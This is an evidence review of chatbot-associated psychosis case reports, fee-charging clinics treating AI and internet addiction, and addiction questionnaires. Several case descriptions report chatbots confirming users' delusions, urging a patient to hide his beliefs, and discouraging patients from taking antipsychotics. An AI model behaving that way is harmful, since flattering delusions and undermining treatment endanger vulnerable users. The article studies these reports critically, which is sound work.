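The case scores "probable" if the scorer counts the relapse as a true re-exposure, and "possible" otherwise. In the WHO-UMC categories it is "possible", because lost sleep and medication could explain it. Sarma, one of the four psychiatrists who published the case, still thinks AI probably doesn't cause psychosis, according to UCSF Magazine.

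### Drugs, missed doses and a changed diagnosis

Several other published cases have a stronger rival explanation than Ms A's did. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man in New Hampshire who called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. He had previously become psychotic after using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and tests suggested that he was using both again. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made him worse by keeping him working when he should have been asleep. They don't mention any chat logs, and he went home the next day. His delusions were about AI, but the report contains little evidence that AI contributed to them.

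*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties in London who took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to GPT-4o about his "spiritual awakening". When he asked whether he had completed life, it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". Shah and Morrin had access to a transcript that began after the drug use and continued until he was in the emergency department. Even so, they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause.

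The transcript is much stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with the man's treatment than that it caused his psychosis. Doctors offered him olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it before he refused. That doesn't prove he would have accepted the drug otherwise.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a similar problem in a 19-year-old. When he came to their clinic, he already believed that he was receiving coded messages from online media. His heavy chatbot use came later, so it can't have started the illness. He improved little over six weeks on tablets, and a peer-support worker then learned that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged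 him to skip doses. The team switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut back on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because both changes happened together, his improvement doesn't show how much the chatbot mattered, although Palaniyappan and Krishnadas observe that the improvement closely followed his acceptance of the injections.

Follow-up can change the interpretation of a case. In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed the course of an illness over time as one test of a valid psychiatric diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department after a week without sleep. She had grandiose delusions and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural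 powers. A doctor who saw her only that week might have reported a case of AI-associated psychosis. About two months later she became depressed, and her diagnosis is now bipolar disorder, which often begins in adolescence and for which her family history put her at higher risk. The chatbot might still have made the first episode happen earlier. She said she stayed up for five hours at night talking to it, and lost sleep can trigger mania. But she probably also had a viral infection and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

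Some reports concern other outcomes. *Suicide Attempt in an Adolescent with Psychotic Depression and ADHD* (2026) describes a 17-year-old with a psychiatric history who took an overdose after talking to a chatbot. His case is relevant to whether chatbots are safe for people who are already ill, but it provides little evidence about whether they make healthy people psychotic.

### Patients without the usual explanations

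A case without the common alternative explanations is stronger evidence than several like the London man's. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with paranoid delusions but no psychiatric history or substance misuse. However, her mother had been treated for depression, and the developer had been under a growing number of stresses before she fell ill.

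A Danish case report posted online in August 2026 comes closest to describing what Torous would call a catalyst. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. His family first noticed a change about a month after the upload, and two months later he was in hospital. His smartwatch recorded around eight hours of sleep a night, although his family remembered him sleeping less during one early trip.

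He is also an unusual test of what happens without treatment, because he later revealed that he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. He recovered anyway, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and in full-time work. But he had kept writing to ChatGPT throughout his hospital stay, while his symptoms were easing, so his recovery doesn't cleanly support the chatbot as the cause. (He was also hiding some symptoms, having worked out what to say in order to go home.)

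The patient's treating psychiatrist and a co-author who had predicted such cases in 2023 agree with him that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. He was finishing a thesis while a close relative was dying and both his parents were seriously ill. Bipolar disorder often begins at his age, sometimes in people with no known family history, and seven months is too short to rule out another episode. His case can defensibly be rated "probable" but not "certain".

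Publicity helped select this case for publication. The student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody followed up. About six months after going home, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that. The publicity could not have altered the log, which he and ChatGPT had written months before.

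| Patient | Other possible causes | Chat log | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Stimulant, antidepressant, lost sleep, earlier depression | Psychiatrists read it | Relapse after three months |
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Cannabis, steroids, lost sleep, earlier drug-induced psychosis | None mentioned | None after the next day |
| Man, 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol, almost no sleep | Psychiatrists read a long transcript | Until after a second, six-week admission |
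| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Psychosis came before heavy use; missed doses | None mentioned | About three months |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Family history, lost sleep, probable infection, caffeine | Parents found it | About two months; bipolar disorder |
| Man, 20s (Danish report, 2026) | Severe family stress; possible first episode of bipolar disorder | Psychiatrist read it months later | Seven months; well |

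### Sakata's 12 patients

The best-known case series appeared on X rather than in a journal. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, posted that he had seen 12 people in hospital after they lost touch with reality "because of AI". Harrison Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* reports that, in the same thread, Sakata called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun". He cautioned that a link is not a cause and that lost sleep, drugs and mood episodes were usually involved as well.

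The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* added three outpatients that December and described the hospital patients as having "AI-induced psychosis". In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata called it "A.I.-aided psychosis", a weaker claim. He also tests language models for dangerous behaviour and advises on their safety, which gives him both relevant expertise and a professional interest in the subject.

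As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have published these 12 patients as a series. Sakata's report that such patients were reaching his hospital is credible, and he was right to warn people without waiting for a journal. But other doctors can't check the patients' drug tests, their earlier diagnoses or the order of events. They also can't tell whether Ms A, whose case came from the same university, is one of the 12. Sakata also didn't publish how many psychotic patients he saw in the same months who had no involvement with AI. If there were 15, 12 would be remarkable, but if there were 500, many of the 12 could be people with ordinary psychosis who happened to use a popular product.

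A paper that reports many "cases" may not describe many patients. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, write that they examined 35 clinical cases, but their table lists 35 publications. These include Østergaard's 2023 editorial, a test of ChatGPT on three invented patients and a study of 36,070 people who used a therapy chatbot. Only four entries are labelled simply "case report". One of those describes a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting a chatbot and became psychotic from bromide poisoning. The harm came from bad advice, not from delusions that he and the chatbot built up together.

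Abesadze and colleagues label another of the 35, Augustin (2025), a "case-based clinical report". *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, published in a German psychiatric journal, takes its example, a 56-year-old man from Connecticut, from the *Wall Street Journal*, so a newspaper story has entered the clinical literature without any new examination of the patient. He is almost certainly the man whose killing of his mother led to the two lawsuits against OpenAI. Details are also lost when cases are summarised. Abesadze and colleagues' summary of Ms A's relapse mentions that she was still using AI and had stopped her medication, but not the restarted stimulant or the lack of sleep before the relapse.

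Case series that start from hospital records avoid some of these problems. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports 28 cases at Vanderbilt and the number of patients whose records were searched. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a Danish records search that found 38 patients with apparent harm.

### Thalidomide, AIDS and the MMR vaccine

Doctors have sometimes been right on very little evidence. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, about thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies normally have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same.

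Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had independently come to suspect thalidomide by the time McBride's letter appeared, and the manufacturers had already withdrawn the drug in West Germany and Britain. The limb defects were so rare that most doctors would never normally see one, so even a small cluster was hard to put down to chance. Researchers could also narrow the danger to a few weeks of early pregnancy. The wave of affected births ended within about nine months of the drug's disappearance, as expected if the drug was the cause. McBride's letter also compared the rate of defects among babies exposed to the drug with the usual rate. Being right about thalidomide did not make McBride reliable, and an Australian tribunal later struck him off the medical register for falsifying data on a different drug.

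In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control described five young gay men in Los Angeles with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection seen almost only in people with badly damaged immune systems. All five had been healthy, and two had died. Within a month, doctors had reported 26 gay men with Kaposi's sarcoma, another rare disease. The June report was right that something new was happening, later named AIDS, but it could not identify the cause. All five men had used inhaled drugs, which some researchers suspected until virologists isolated the actual cause, HIV, in 1983.

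In a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism, and reported that the parents of eight linked the onset of symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. But about nine in ten British toddlers got the vaccine, at around the age when parents first notice autism. Thousands of families could therefore have truthfully reported the same sequence even if the vaccine had no effect.

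The selection of the children was also dishonest. The paper presented them as consecutive referrals, meaning the doctors had taken every suitable child in the order they arrived, but some families had come through anti-vaccine campaigners. Wakefield had also not disclosed that a lawyer preparing to sue the manufacturers was paying him. The journalist Brian Deer later found that some of the children had shown symptoms before their vaccination. Other researchers tested the claim quickly. A British study of 498 autistic children found no support for it in 1999, and in 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no more autism among the vaccinated. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010, and by then many parents had refused the vaccine.

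Like the MMR cases, the chatbot cases will include many coincidences, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and psychosis is much more common than the limb defects caused by thalidomide. "Chatbot use" is also a vague exposure. Weeks of all-night conversation with one unusually agreeable model would be much more specific, and Ms A's first episode and the London man's both involved GPT-4o. If that model was particularly harmful, new cases should have fallen as OpenAI changed it, as the birth defects did when thalidomide was withdrawn. Case reports can't show such a fall, because the number doctors publish depends on how much attention the subject is getting.

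The chatbot cases have one advantage over Wakefield's. The parents of his patients had only the timing as evidence, whereas a chat log can contain the patient's delusion almost word for word, alongside the chatbot's replies. Such a log links the chatbot to the content of the delusion more firmly than to the onset of the illness.

A hospital could improve on every published report at little cost by studying consecutive patients. Staff would ask everyone admitted with a first episode of psychosis about chatbots, sleep and drugs, request their chat logs, and follow them for at least a year. Patients who had never used a chatbot would be as important as those who had, because they would show what psychosis looks like without one.

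## Reports from clinics that sell treatment

Staff at a technology addiction centre may spend weeks observing a client who can't stop using chatbots, which few hospital psychiatrists can do. The centre also sells the treatment, so its staff have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or professional stake that could bias what they report. Having a stake doesn't prove bias, but a clinic's figures can mislead even if all its staff are honest.

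### reSTART

The best-documented of these centres is reSTART, near Seattle. Its co-founder Hilarie Cash was a therapist, though not an addiction specialist, when she took on a client whose online gaming seemed to be wrecking his marriage and his job. More such clients followed. "I kept seeing the same variable showing up again and again," she recalls in Jezebel's *These people are so addicted to the Internet*, referring to the internet. The clients' troubles were real, but many of them were early adopters in a region that is home to Microsoft and Amazon, where the internet would have been part of most therapy clients' lives, whatever their problem.

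Cash and Cosette Rae opened the reSTART centre in 2009. According to Scientific American's *Breaking free from the Web*, a 45-day stay cost $14,500, and the first client was a 19-year-old who played World of Warcraft until he fell asleep at the keyboard. Prospective clients could check themselves against 12 signs on the centre's website, including euphoria while using a computer, dishonesty with other people, and physical changes such as backaches, headaches or weight gain. Three or four "yes" answers suggested possible abuse, and five or more pointed to addiction. No single sign was required, so a person could reach five while doing well at work.

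Cash and Rae later cited another researcher's stricter rule, which required all five core signs and at least one of three others. In *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future*, van Rooij and Prause (2014) found that the best-known sets of criteria agree on loss of control, preoccupation and harm to a person's life, but not on tolerance, withdrawal or craving. Without a settled definition, a clinic's choice of checklist partly determines who counts as ill.

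reSTART now treats a wider range of problems. When Arizona Public Radio (2013) visited, the clinic had seven beds, and its clients were young men who mostly struggled with video games. That same year, a client told Crosscut's *Inside Redmond's rehab center for Internet addicts* (2013) that he had wasted his days reading online and watching Netflix. The price also rose, to $25,000 for the first 45 days plus $8,500 for the first month of aftercare, according to KUOW's *Fighting Video Game Addiction At This King County Retreat*.

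By 2026 the centre was treating people for compulsive chatbot use and charging about $1,000 a day, roughly three times its 2009 rate without adjusting for inflation. *What is tech addiction?* (Stoller, 2026) describes one person it treated, Sarah Hill, who flunked out of college after her use of Character.AI took over her life. Hill considers the treatment worth the money.

### What the founders disclosed

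Cash, Rae and colleagues (2012), in *Internet Addiction*, reviewed research on the condition and argued that the next DSM should include it. They listed reSTART, a treatment centre, in their affiliations and stated in the text that they worked there or had done so. But they did not say that two of them founded the centre, what it charged, or that a DSM entry might lead insurers to pay for its treatment.

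The abstract of Cash and colleagues' paper gives "alarming" prevalence rates of 1.5% to 8.2%. The body of the paper gives a range of 0.3% to 38%, which they attribute to inconsistent criteria and highly selective online samples.

Cash and colleagues also present the first results from reSTART's own clients. Of 19 adults who completed the programme, 14 improved significantly, four showed no reliable change and one got worse. They call these results preliminary, because the sample was small, the clients rated themselves and there was no control group. They nevertheless write that "there is evidence that the program is responsible for most of the improvements", but without a control group the results provide no such evidence.

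The questionnaire also didn't measure internet use. It asked about distress, relationships and how well people coped with work and other social roles. The programme combined abstinence from technology with more than a dozen other treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy, drug and alcohol treatment, and time with animals. If a depressed man felt better after 45 days in the programme, that would not show that he had been addicted to the internet.

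### How an honest clinic's caseload misleads

Few people will cross the country and pay tens of thousands of dollars to treat a mild problem. Nathan, a teenager in 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*, realised at a sleepover in 2023 that he would rather be talking to Character.AI than to his friends, and deleted the app the next morning. He went back to it for a few months, then deleted it again. Therapists at a residential clinic would never have met him. Therapists who see only the people who couldn't stop on their own will tend to think hardly anyone can. Patricia and Jacob Cohen named this error "the clinician's illusion" in 1984.

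People with several problems are also overrepresented in clinics, because each problem is another reason to seek help. Suppose 10,000 people can't control their chatbot use, and 1,000 of them are also depressed. If 1% of those without depression and 10% of those with it enter treatment, the clinics will see 90 people who are not depressed and 100 who are. More than half of their clients will be depressed, compared with one in ten of all the people who can't control their chatbot use. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this bias in hospital records in 1946.

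QOSHE's *Inside the Seattle clinic that treats tech addiction like heroin* (2026) reproduces part of a longer *Fortune* feature, which describes Hill as a young woman so absorbed in virtual reality and video games that she had stopped seeing friends and brushing her teeth. She calls virtual reality, not the chatbot, "the meth of drugs". Her case could equally well illustrate an article about addiction to AI, gaming or virtual reality.

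Improvement after treatment is hard to interpret because people usually seek help when things are at their worst. Thom Piasecki, whom KUOW interviewed at reSTART, had been gaming 14 hours a day. He had lost his job and broken up with his girlfriend shortly before he arrived. Many people in that position would feel somewhat better two months later wherever they spent the time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and only a comparison with similar untreated people can separate it from the effect of treatment.

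Success rates rise further when a clinic leaves out the people who quit. Cash and colleagues counted only clients who finished and did not report how many had started. If 30 had started and the 11 who left early had not improved, the success rate would have been 47% instead of 74%.

Clients' accounts are less independent than they sound, because treatment teaches people to see their problem as an addiction. Nextgov's *The Rise of the Internet-Addiction Industry* (2015) reports that reSTART's programme does this explicitly. One of its clients, Chloe Mason, was convinced that the numbness, tiredness and agitation she felt after giving up her devices were withdrawal. She may have been right, but being 19 and newly arrived in a strange place could also explain those feelings. In WHYY's *‘Tech addicts’ seek solace in 12 steps and rehab*, another 19-year-old, whose parents had insisted that he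 get help, recalls that he "had to be convinced that this was a 'thing'".

### Why official recognition is worth money

American insurers generally pay for psychiatric care only if the clinician records a recognised diagnosis and the insurer accepts that the treatment is medically necessary. In 2013 Kimberly Young, who had devised a well-known internet-addiction questionnaire, launched a ten-day hospital programme for internet addiction in Pennsylvania. Neporent (2013) reported in *Hospital First in US to Treat Internet Addiction* that patients would have to pay the $14,000 fee themselves because the condition was not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis.

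A clinic can sometimes get around this by billing for a different condition. According to Stoller, insurers may cover a stay at reSTART for associated disorders such as depression and anxiety. A researcher who searched the insurance claims might therefore find no mention of chatbots. The researcher might also overestimate how often depression accompanies compulsive chatbot use, since clinicians have a financial reason to record depression.

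A 60-day stay at $1,000 a day costs $60,000. If insurers paid for it, the clinic could treat many people who can't afford it now. When the WHO added gaming disorder to the ICD, VICE's *Inside a rehab for video game addicts* described the decision as the recognition Cash had been hoping for since reSTART opened. The South China Morning Post, in *Debate about treating video game addiction continues despite status as WHO-recognised illness*, expected the decision to help a wider industry of consultants, apps, camps and self-help books. But an ICD entry doesn't oblige insurers to pay, and American insurers still use codes from a version of the older ICD-10.

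Insurance cover would also help families who need treatment, so clinics can campaign for recognition both to help patients and to bring in money. An outsider can't tell how much each motive matters.

### How clinics advertise treatment for AI addiction

UKAT, a British rehab provider, acknowledges on its web page *What Is AI Addiction?* that no doctor can formally diagnose the condition and that no treatment exists specifically for it. It also describes a study of more than 3,800 adolescents in which existing mental health difficulties predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. UKAT accepts that this suggests struggling people may turn to AI, rather than that AI made them ill.

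UKAT then lists six possible signs, including anxiety when AI is unavailable, and advises readers not to wait until the problem has a formal name. The page ends by offering UKAT's rehab programmes and inviting readers to call for help deciding whether professional support is the right next step, so the company that would provide the treatment also offers to advise callers on whether they need it.

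In a 2025 paper that UKAT cites, *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept at all. In its text, UKAT mentions only that some academics urge caution about calling the problem an addiction "too soon", which suggests that recognition is a matter of time. A reader who sees a list of journal articles at the foot of the page could easily assume that they all support the clinic.

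Other providers explain chatbot use in terms of the conditions they already treat. Prescott House, a men's centre, treats "love addiction", and its *When the Algorithm Loves You Back* presents chatbots as a new gateway to that condition. Prescott House might therefore treat a man who spends his nights with an AI girlfriend for love addiction, while reSTART might treat him for technology addiction and a psychiatrist might diagnose depression. Windmill Wellness Ranch's *AI Addiction* puts a phone number directly above its academic references, and the title of one reference is a question about whether generative AI addiction is a new behavioural disorder.

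Providers also cite one another as authorities. Rae told *Fortune* that she worried chatbots could become "substitute attachment figures" for young people. *Teen social media addiction pushes families toward rehab* repeats her warning and follows it with a passage for "treatment seekers" that cites court verdicts, brain research and clinical evidence. Repeating the warning on more sites doesn't add evidence for it, because it is still one clinic owner's worry.

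The label "addiction" may do some harm. Ian Anderson of the California Institute of Technology and Wendy Wood of the University of Southern California found in surveys that people who described their Instagram use as an addiction felt stuck and less confident that they could change. If the same applies to chatbots, a clinic's advertisement that uses the label could make some readers feel less able to cut back without help, and so more likely to pay for treatment.

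### Free groups

Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA) is a free 12-step group run by volunteers. It holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, with people from more than 80 countries, according to K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report. The report describes an influx of chatbot users but gives no number.

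Some reports of heavy chatbot use come from people with no treatment to sell, which removes one reason to doubt their accounts. David, a 40-year-old web developer who sometimes spent eight working hours a day on chatbots, told 404 Media that his therapist had dismissed the problem. Aspen Deguzman, 18, used to lie awake talking to characters on Character.AI. Each of them set up a recovery forum on Reddit, and Deguzman's has more than 800 members.

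Free groups can still exaggerate. *Recovering from AI Addiction*, a page by Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, asserts that internet and technology addiction changes the brain much as alcohol and heroin do, and counts AI addiction as a type of this condition. It also offers a ten-question checklist. One sentence about recovery refers to members' "impulsive buying dependence", which suggests that someone adapted the page from one about shopping. Members of such groups often repeat a popular theory about dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, but nobody has measured their dopamine levels.

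The free groups are not entirely separate from the clinics either. According to WIRED's *Could I break my addiction to my phone via my phone?* (2019), the oldest ITAA group, which began near Seattle in about 2009, was connected to reSTART.

### The Chinese camps

When reSTART opened, it praised China and South Korea for treating internet addiction as a leading public health danger and complained that the United States was slower to act. China then had about 400 private clinics and camps for young people (a CNN figure that Scientific American repeated), and some of them were brutal.

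In Linyi, Shandong province, the psychiatrist Yang Yongxin gave electric shocks to teenagers whose parents had committed them for internet addiction. He had treated about 3,000 young people by July 2009, when China's health ministry told hospitals to stop using the method because nobody had shown that it was safe or effective. The following month, staff at a camp in the city of Nanning beat a 15-year-old, Deng Senshan, who died within a day of arriving. Deaths continued, and in 2017 an 18-year-old died two days after his parents sent him to a camp in Anhui province.

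Parents bought the treatment, and their children had no say and often no way to complain. If a teenager insisted he wasn't ill, staff could treat that as a symptom of his illness. Yang claimed that 96% of his patients improved, but this was not good evidence that the treatment worked, or even that the disease existed, because patients who feared another shock had a strong reason to say they felt better.

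American programmes such as reSTART rely on therapy, not on beatings or shocks. But parents sometimes decide to send their children there too. Nextgov reports that Griffin, a 16-year-old gamer in California, woke one night to find he was leaving at once for a wilderness programme in Utah that cost $25,000 to $30,000. His mother had not warned him because she feared he would refuse. Both believe the programme helped him.

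### Companies, researchers and expert witnesses

The same two questions apply to anyone with a stake: what do they gain if people believe them, and how much of the evidence do they control?

Technology companies gain if nobody recognises a disorder, and, as Stoller notes, they are quick to point out that the DSM doesn't list tech addiction. Games companies campaigned against the WHO's decision on gaming disorder, and the head of Instagram has testified in court that social media is not "clinically addictive". These companies control far more evidence than any clinic, because they hold the usage records of people who stay well as well as those who don't. An AI company can publish reassuring figures and withhold alarming ones. Investors also have a financial interest. Nir Eyal, an author and technology investor, dismisses some of the concern about tech addiction as a "moral panic".

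Company funding can influence research without anyone inventing data. A sponsor can choose a question that is likely to have a convenient answer, or decline to pay for a follow-up. In a 2017 Cochrane review of research on drugs and medical devices, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But a finding is more believable when it hurts the company that reports it. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that some of ChatGPT's heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent that, though the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely.

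Lawyers can bias expert testimony by choosing whom to hire. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, was an expert witness for the plaintiff in the case against Meta and YouTube. She had earlier predicted, in KQED's *There's growing consensus the internet is addictive*, that internet addiction would become a validated diagnosis. The plaintiff's lawyers could look for an expert who already agreed with them, and defence lawyers can do the same. A jury that hears from people at either end of the debate may wrongly conclude that the profession is evenly split.

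Courts have a safeguard that clinic websites lack. In American federal cases, an expert hired to testify must normally disclose their fee and list the cases in which they testified during the previous four years. The other side can then ask about both.

Official recognition matters to lawyers as well as to clinics. Matt Bergman, who sues social media companies on behalf of teenagers, told the South China Morning Post that wider acceptance of video game addiction would make it harder for courts to exclude experts on the subject. Like clinics, lawyers see a selected group of people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) reports that hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency have contacted Meetali Jain, the lawyer who worked with the Human Line Project. The article describes chatbot addiction as especially common among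 boys and men. That could be true of users in general, or only of the people whose families call a lawyer.

### What clinicians see first

Clinicians can fairly reply that somebody has to notice a new problem before anyone can fund a study of it, and that person is often a therapist with a distressed client. Earning money from treating a problem also doesn't mean the problem is imaginary, since cardiologists are paid to treat heart disease. reSTART charges fees, but Hill may still have failed her classes because she couldn't stop using Character.AI.

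Cash's record partly supports this reply. She was treating people for compulsive gaming long before the WHO adopted gaming disorder in 2019, and she was right that some of them were in serious trouble. But her centre had proposed a much broader illness that also covered the use of Facebook and text messages, and neither manual has accepted it. Therapists' reports of harm deserve more trust than their theories about which disease caused it.

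Charles O'Brien, who chaired the DSM-5 work group on addiction, told Nextgov that a treatment programme doesn't prove that a condition is an addiction. In a free country, he said, anyone can offer to treat anything, "including possession by the devil or by space people". By the same reasoning, a condition may be real even if the programmes that treat it are expensive.

### Checks for a clinic's report

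Five checks help separate what a clinic has observed from what it hopes is true. The last column applies them to the 2012 reSTART results.

| Check | What a good report contains | Cash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Who owns the clinic, what it charges and how the authors would gain from recognition | Affiliation only |
| Consecutive patients | Everyone who started treatment, in order of arrival | 19 people who finished |
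| Independent diagnosis | An assessment before treatment by a clinician with no stake, who looks for functional impairment and other illnesses | None reported |
| Comparison group | Similar people who received different treatment or were still waiting | None |
| Published follow-up | Results a year later for everyone who started, including dropouts | Short-term results only |

A small clinic could meet most of these standards. If more people apply than it has beds for, and none needs urgent care, it can draw lots for the next place and give the same questionnaire to those still waiting. At the one-year follow-up, it can report two success rates, one that leaves out the people it couldn't reach and one that counts them all as failures, which is the lowest the true rate could be.

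Families can ask for much the same information before they pay: who makes the diagnosis and whether that person works for the clinic, how many of the last 20 clients left early, and how all 20 were doing a year later.

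## Questionnaires and prevalence surveys

Clinics see only the people who come for treatment. A survey can also reach people who don't, so in principle it can measure prevalence, the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Researchers have estimated the prevalence of internet addiction, and more recently of AI addiction, with short questionnaires, counting anyone with enough "yes" answers as addicted. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the questions, who answers them and how many "yes" answers are enough.

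### Did internet addiction begin as a joke?

In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg, a psychiatrist in Manhattan, invented "Internet Addiction Disorder" to make fun of the DSM. His post imitated the manual's criteria for drug dependence. According to a Spanish website's transcript, *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* (Goldberg, 1995), a diagnosis required three or more of seven symptoms within the same 12 months. The symptoms included needing more and more time online and spending a great deal of time on activities such as buying books about the internet.

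According to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous*, colleagues confessed in earnest that they were hooked, Goldberg then set up an Internet Addiction Support Group, and hundreds of self-described addicts came forward. In the transcript, however, the criteria and the group appear in the same message, so the group may have been part of the joke from the start.

The idea behind the diagnosis is older than this joke, although sceptics like to say the diagnosis began with it. In July 1994, eight months before the post, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hooked On-Line* quoted a computer technician who thought he had been addicted to talking to people online, sometimes for eight or nine hours at a time. *Internet addiction among young Bangladeshi adults* (Griffiths and Mamun, 2020) points out that the British psychologist Mark Griffiths published a paper on "technological addictions" in February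 1995.

The American psychologist Kimberly Young may also have started before Goldberg. Greg Beato's *Internet Addiction* (Reason, 2010) dates the start of her formal research to a year before the parody. The University of Pittsburgh's *Has surfing the 'Net become a preoccupation?* (1997) is less definite. It says that in about 1994 a friend who had read a humorous article about obsessive internet users called Young and suggested she study them. She did little until another friend called to complain about a husband who was spending some 40 hours a week online. The article doesn't date the second call or Young's first survey. If the first friend did call in 1994, the humorous article can't have been Goldberg's, but Young was recalling this three years later. Goldberg gave the disorder its best-known name, but people were already worried about the behaviour.

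### Young's eight questions

Young adapted the DSM's criteria for pathological gambling into eight yes-or-no questions, which she reprints in a 1999 chapter, *Internet Addiction*. They ask whether a person:

1. is preoccupied with the internet
2. needs more and more time online to be satisfied
3. has repeatedly failed to cut back
4. feels restless, moody, depressed or irritable when trying to cut back
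5. stays online longer than intended
6. has risked losing an important relationship, a job or an educational opportunity
7. has lied about their use
8. goes online to escape problems or a low mood

Young counted a person as addicted if they answered "yes" to at least five of the questions, unless a manic episode explained the behaviour better. She took that cutoff from the gambling diagnosis rather than deriving it by testing the questions on people whom clinicians had already found to be ill or well.

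She then looked for volunteers. Her paper, presented in August 1996 and published in 1998, lists newspaper advertisements, flyers on college campuses, web searches for "Internet addiction", and notices in online groups for people who thought they were addicted. One of these groups was the Internet Addiction Support Group, so the audience for Goldberg's parody supplied some of the participants in the first well-known study of the condition. Of 496 people who gave usable answers, 396 (80%) met the cut-off.

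The 80% reflects where Young advertised, so it can't be a prevalence. Selection also affects her findings about harm. Young reports in the 1999 chapter that 53% of the addicts she surveyed had serious relationship problems. But someone whose marriage is suffering has more reason to answer an advertisement about internet addiction than a happily married person who is online just as much.

Young also had a stake in the answer. In June 1996, two months before she presented her results, O'Reilly's *Internet addiction* in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* mentioned that a psychologist had already set up a Centre for Online Addiction. Reason's *Web Heads* (1999) names Young as the centre's founder and chief executive and lists its online counselling at $55 for 50 minutes. Young acknowledged, however, that her questionnaire needed further study to establish its construct validity, meaning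 whether it measures the condition it is supposed to measure.

National estimates appeared before anyone had done that work. Maressa Hecht Orzack, who ran a computer addiction service at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, and others guessed that 4% of the 20 million Americans then online, or 800,000 people, might be addicted. They had no survey and used alcoholism rates as a rough guide. In 1999 the psychologist David Greenfield reported a figure of 6% from a questionnaire on the ABC News website, in which 990 of 17,251 respondents (5.7%) answered like addicts. But ABC had posted the questionnaire alongside its coverage of internet addiction, which probably attracted readers who were worried about themselves.

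### Why borrowed questions produce addicts

A researcher who rewrites gambling criteria for another activity assumes that the activity can be addictive in the way gambling is. The answers can't test that assumption, because every "yes" counts as a symptom whatever the reason for it. This would be true even for a programmer who is good at her job, sleeps well and sees her friends, if she answered Young's questions with "chatbot" in place of "internet".

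| Question | Why she truthfully answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| Are you preoccupied with it? | On the train home she plans what to build with it tomorrow |
| Do you need more and more time with it? | Her projects have become more ambitious |
| Are you irritable when you cut down? | She tried a week without it and found her work tedious |
| Do you stay on longer than you intended? | She likes to finish what she has started |
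| Do you use it to escape a low mood? | After a bad day she asks it for silly stories |

She answered "yes" to five questions, so she counts as addicted, although nothing in her life has gone wrong. Only the question about relationships, work and education directly covers functional impairment, and she reached the cut-off without it. Goldberg's parody was stricter because it required "clinically significant impairment or distress" as well as the symptoms.

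It might not help a user to explain that she needs the chatbot for work. Young warned clinicians that patients who met all eight criteria could mask their symptoms by saying things such as "I need this as part of my job". Some patients do make excuses, but a clinician who follows this advice needs some other way to recognise the ones who are telling the truth.

Borrowed questions can also create a link with mental illness. Two of Young's eight questions mention depression or low mood, so a depressed person has two extra chances to score. If researchers find that people with high scores are more depressed, part of that association comes from the questionnaire.

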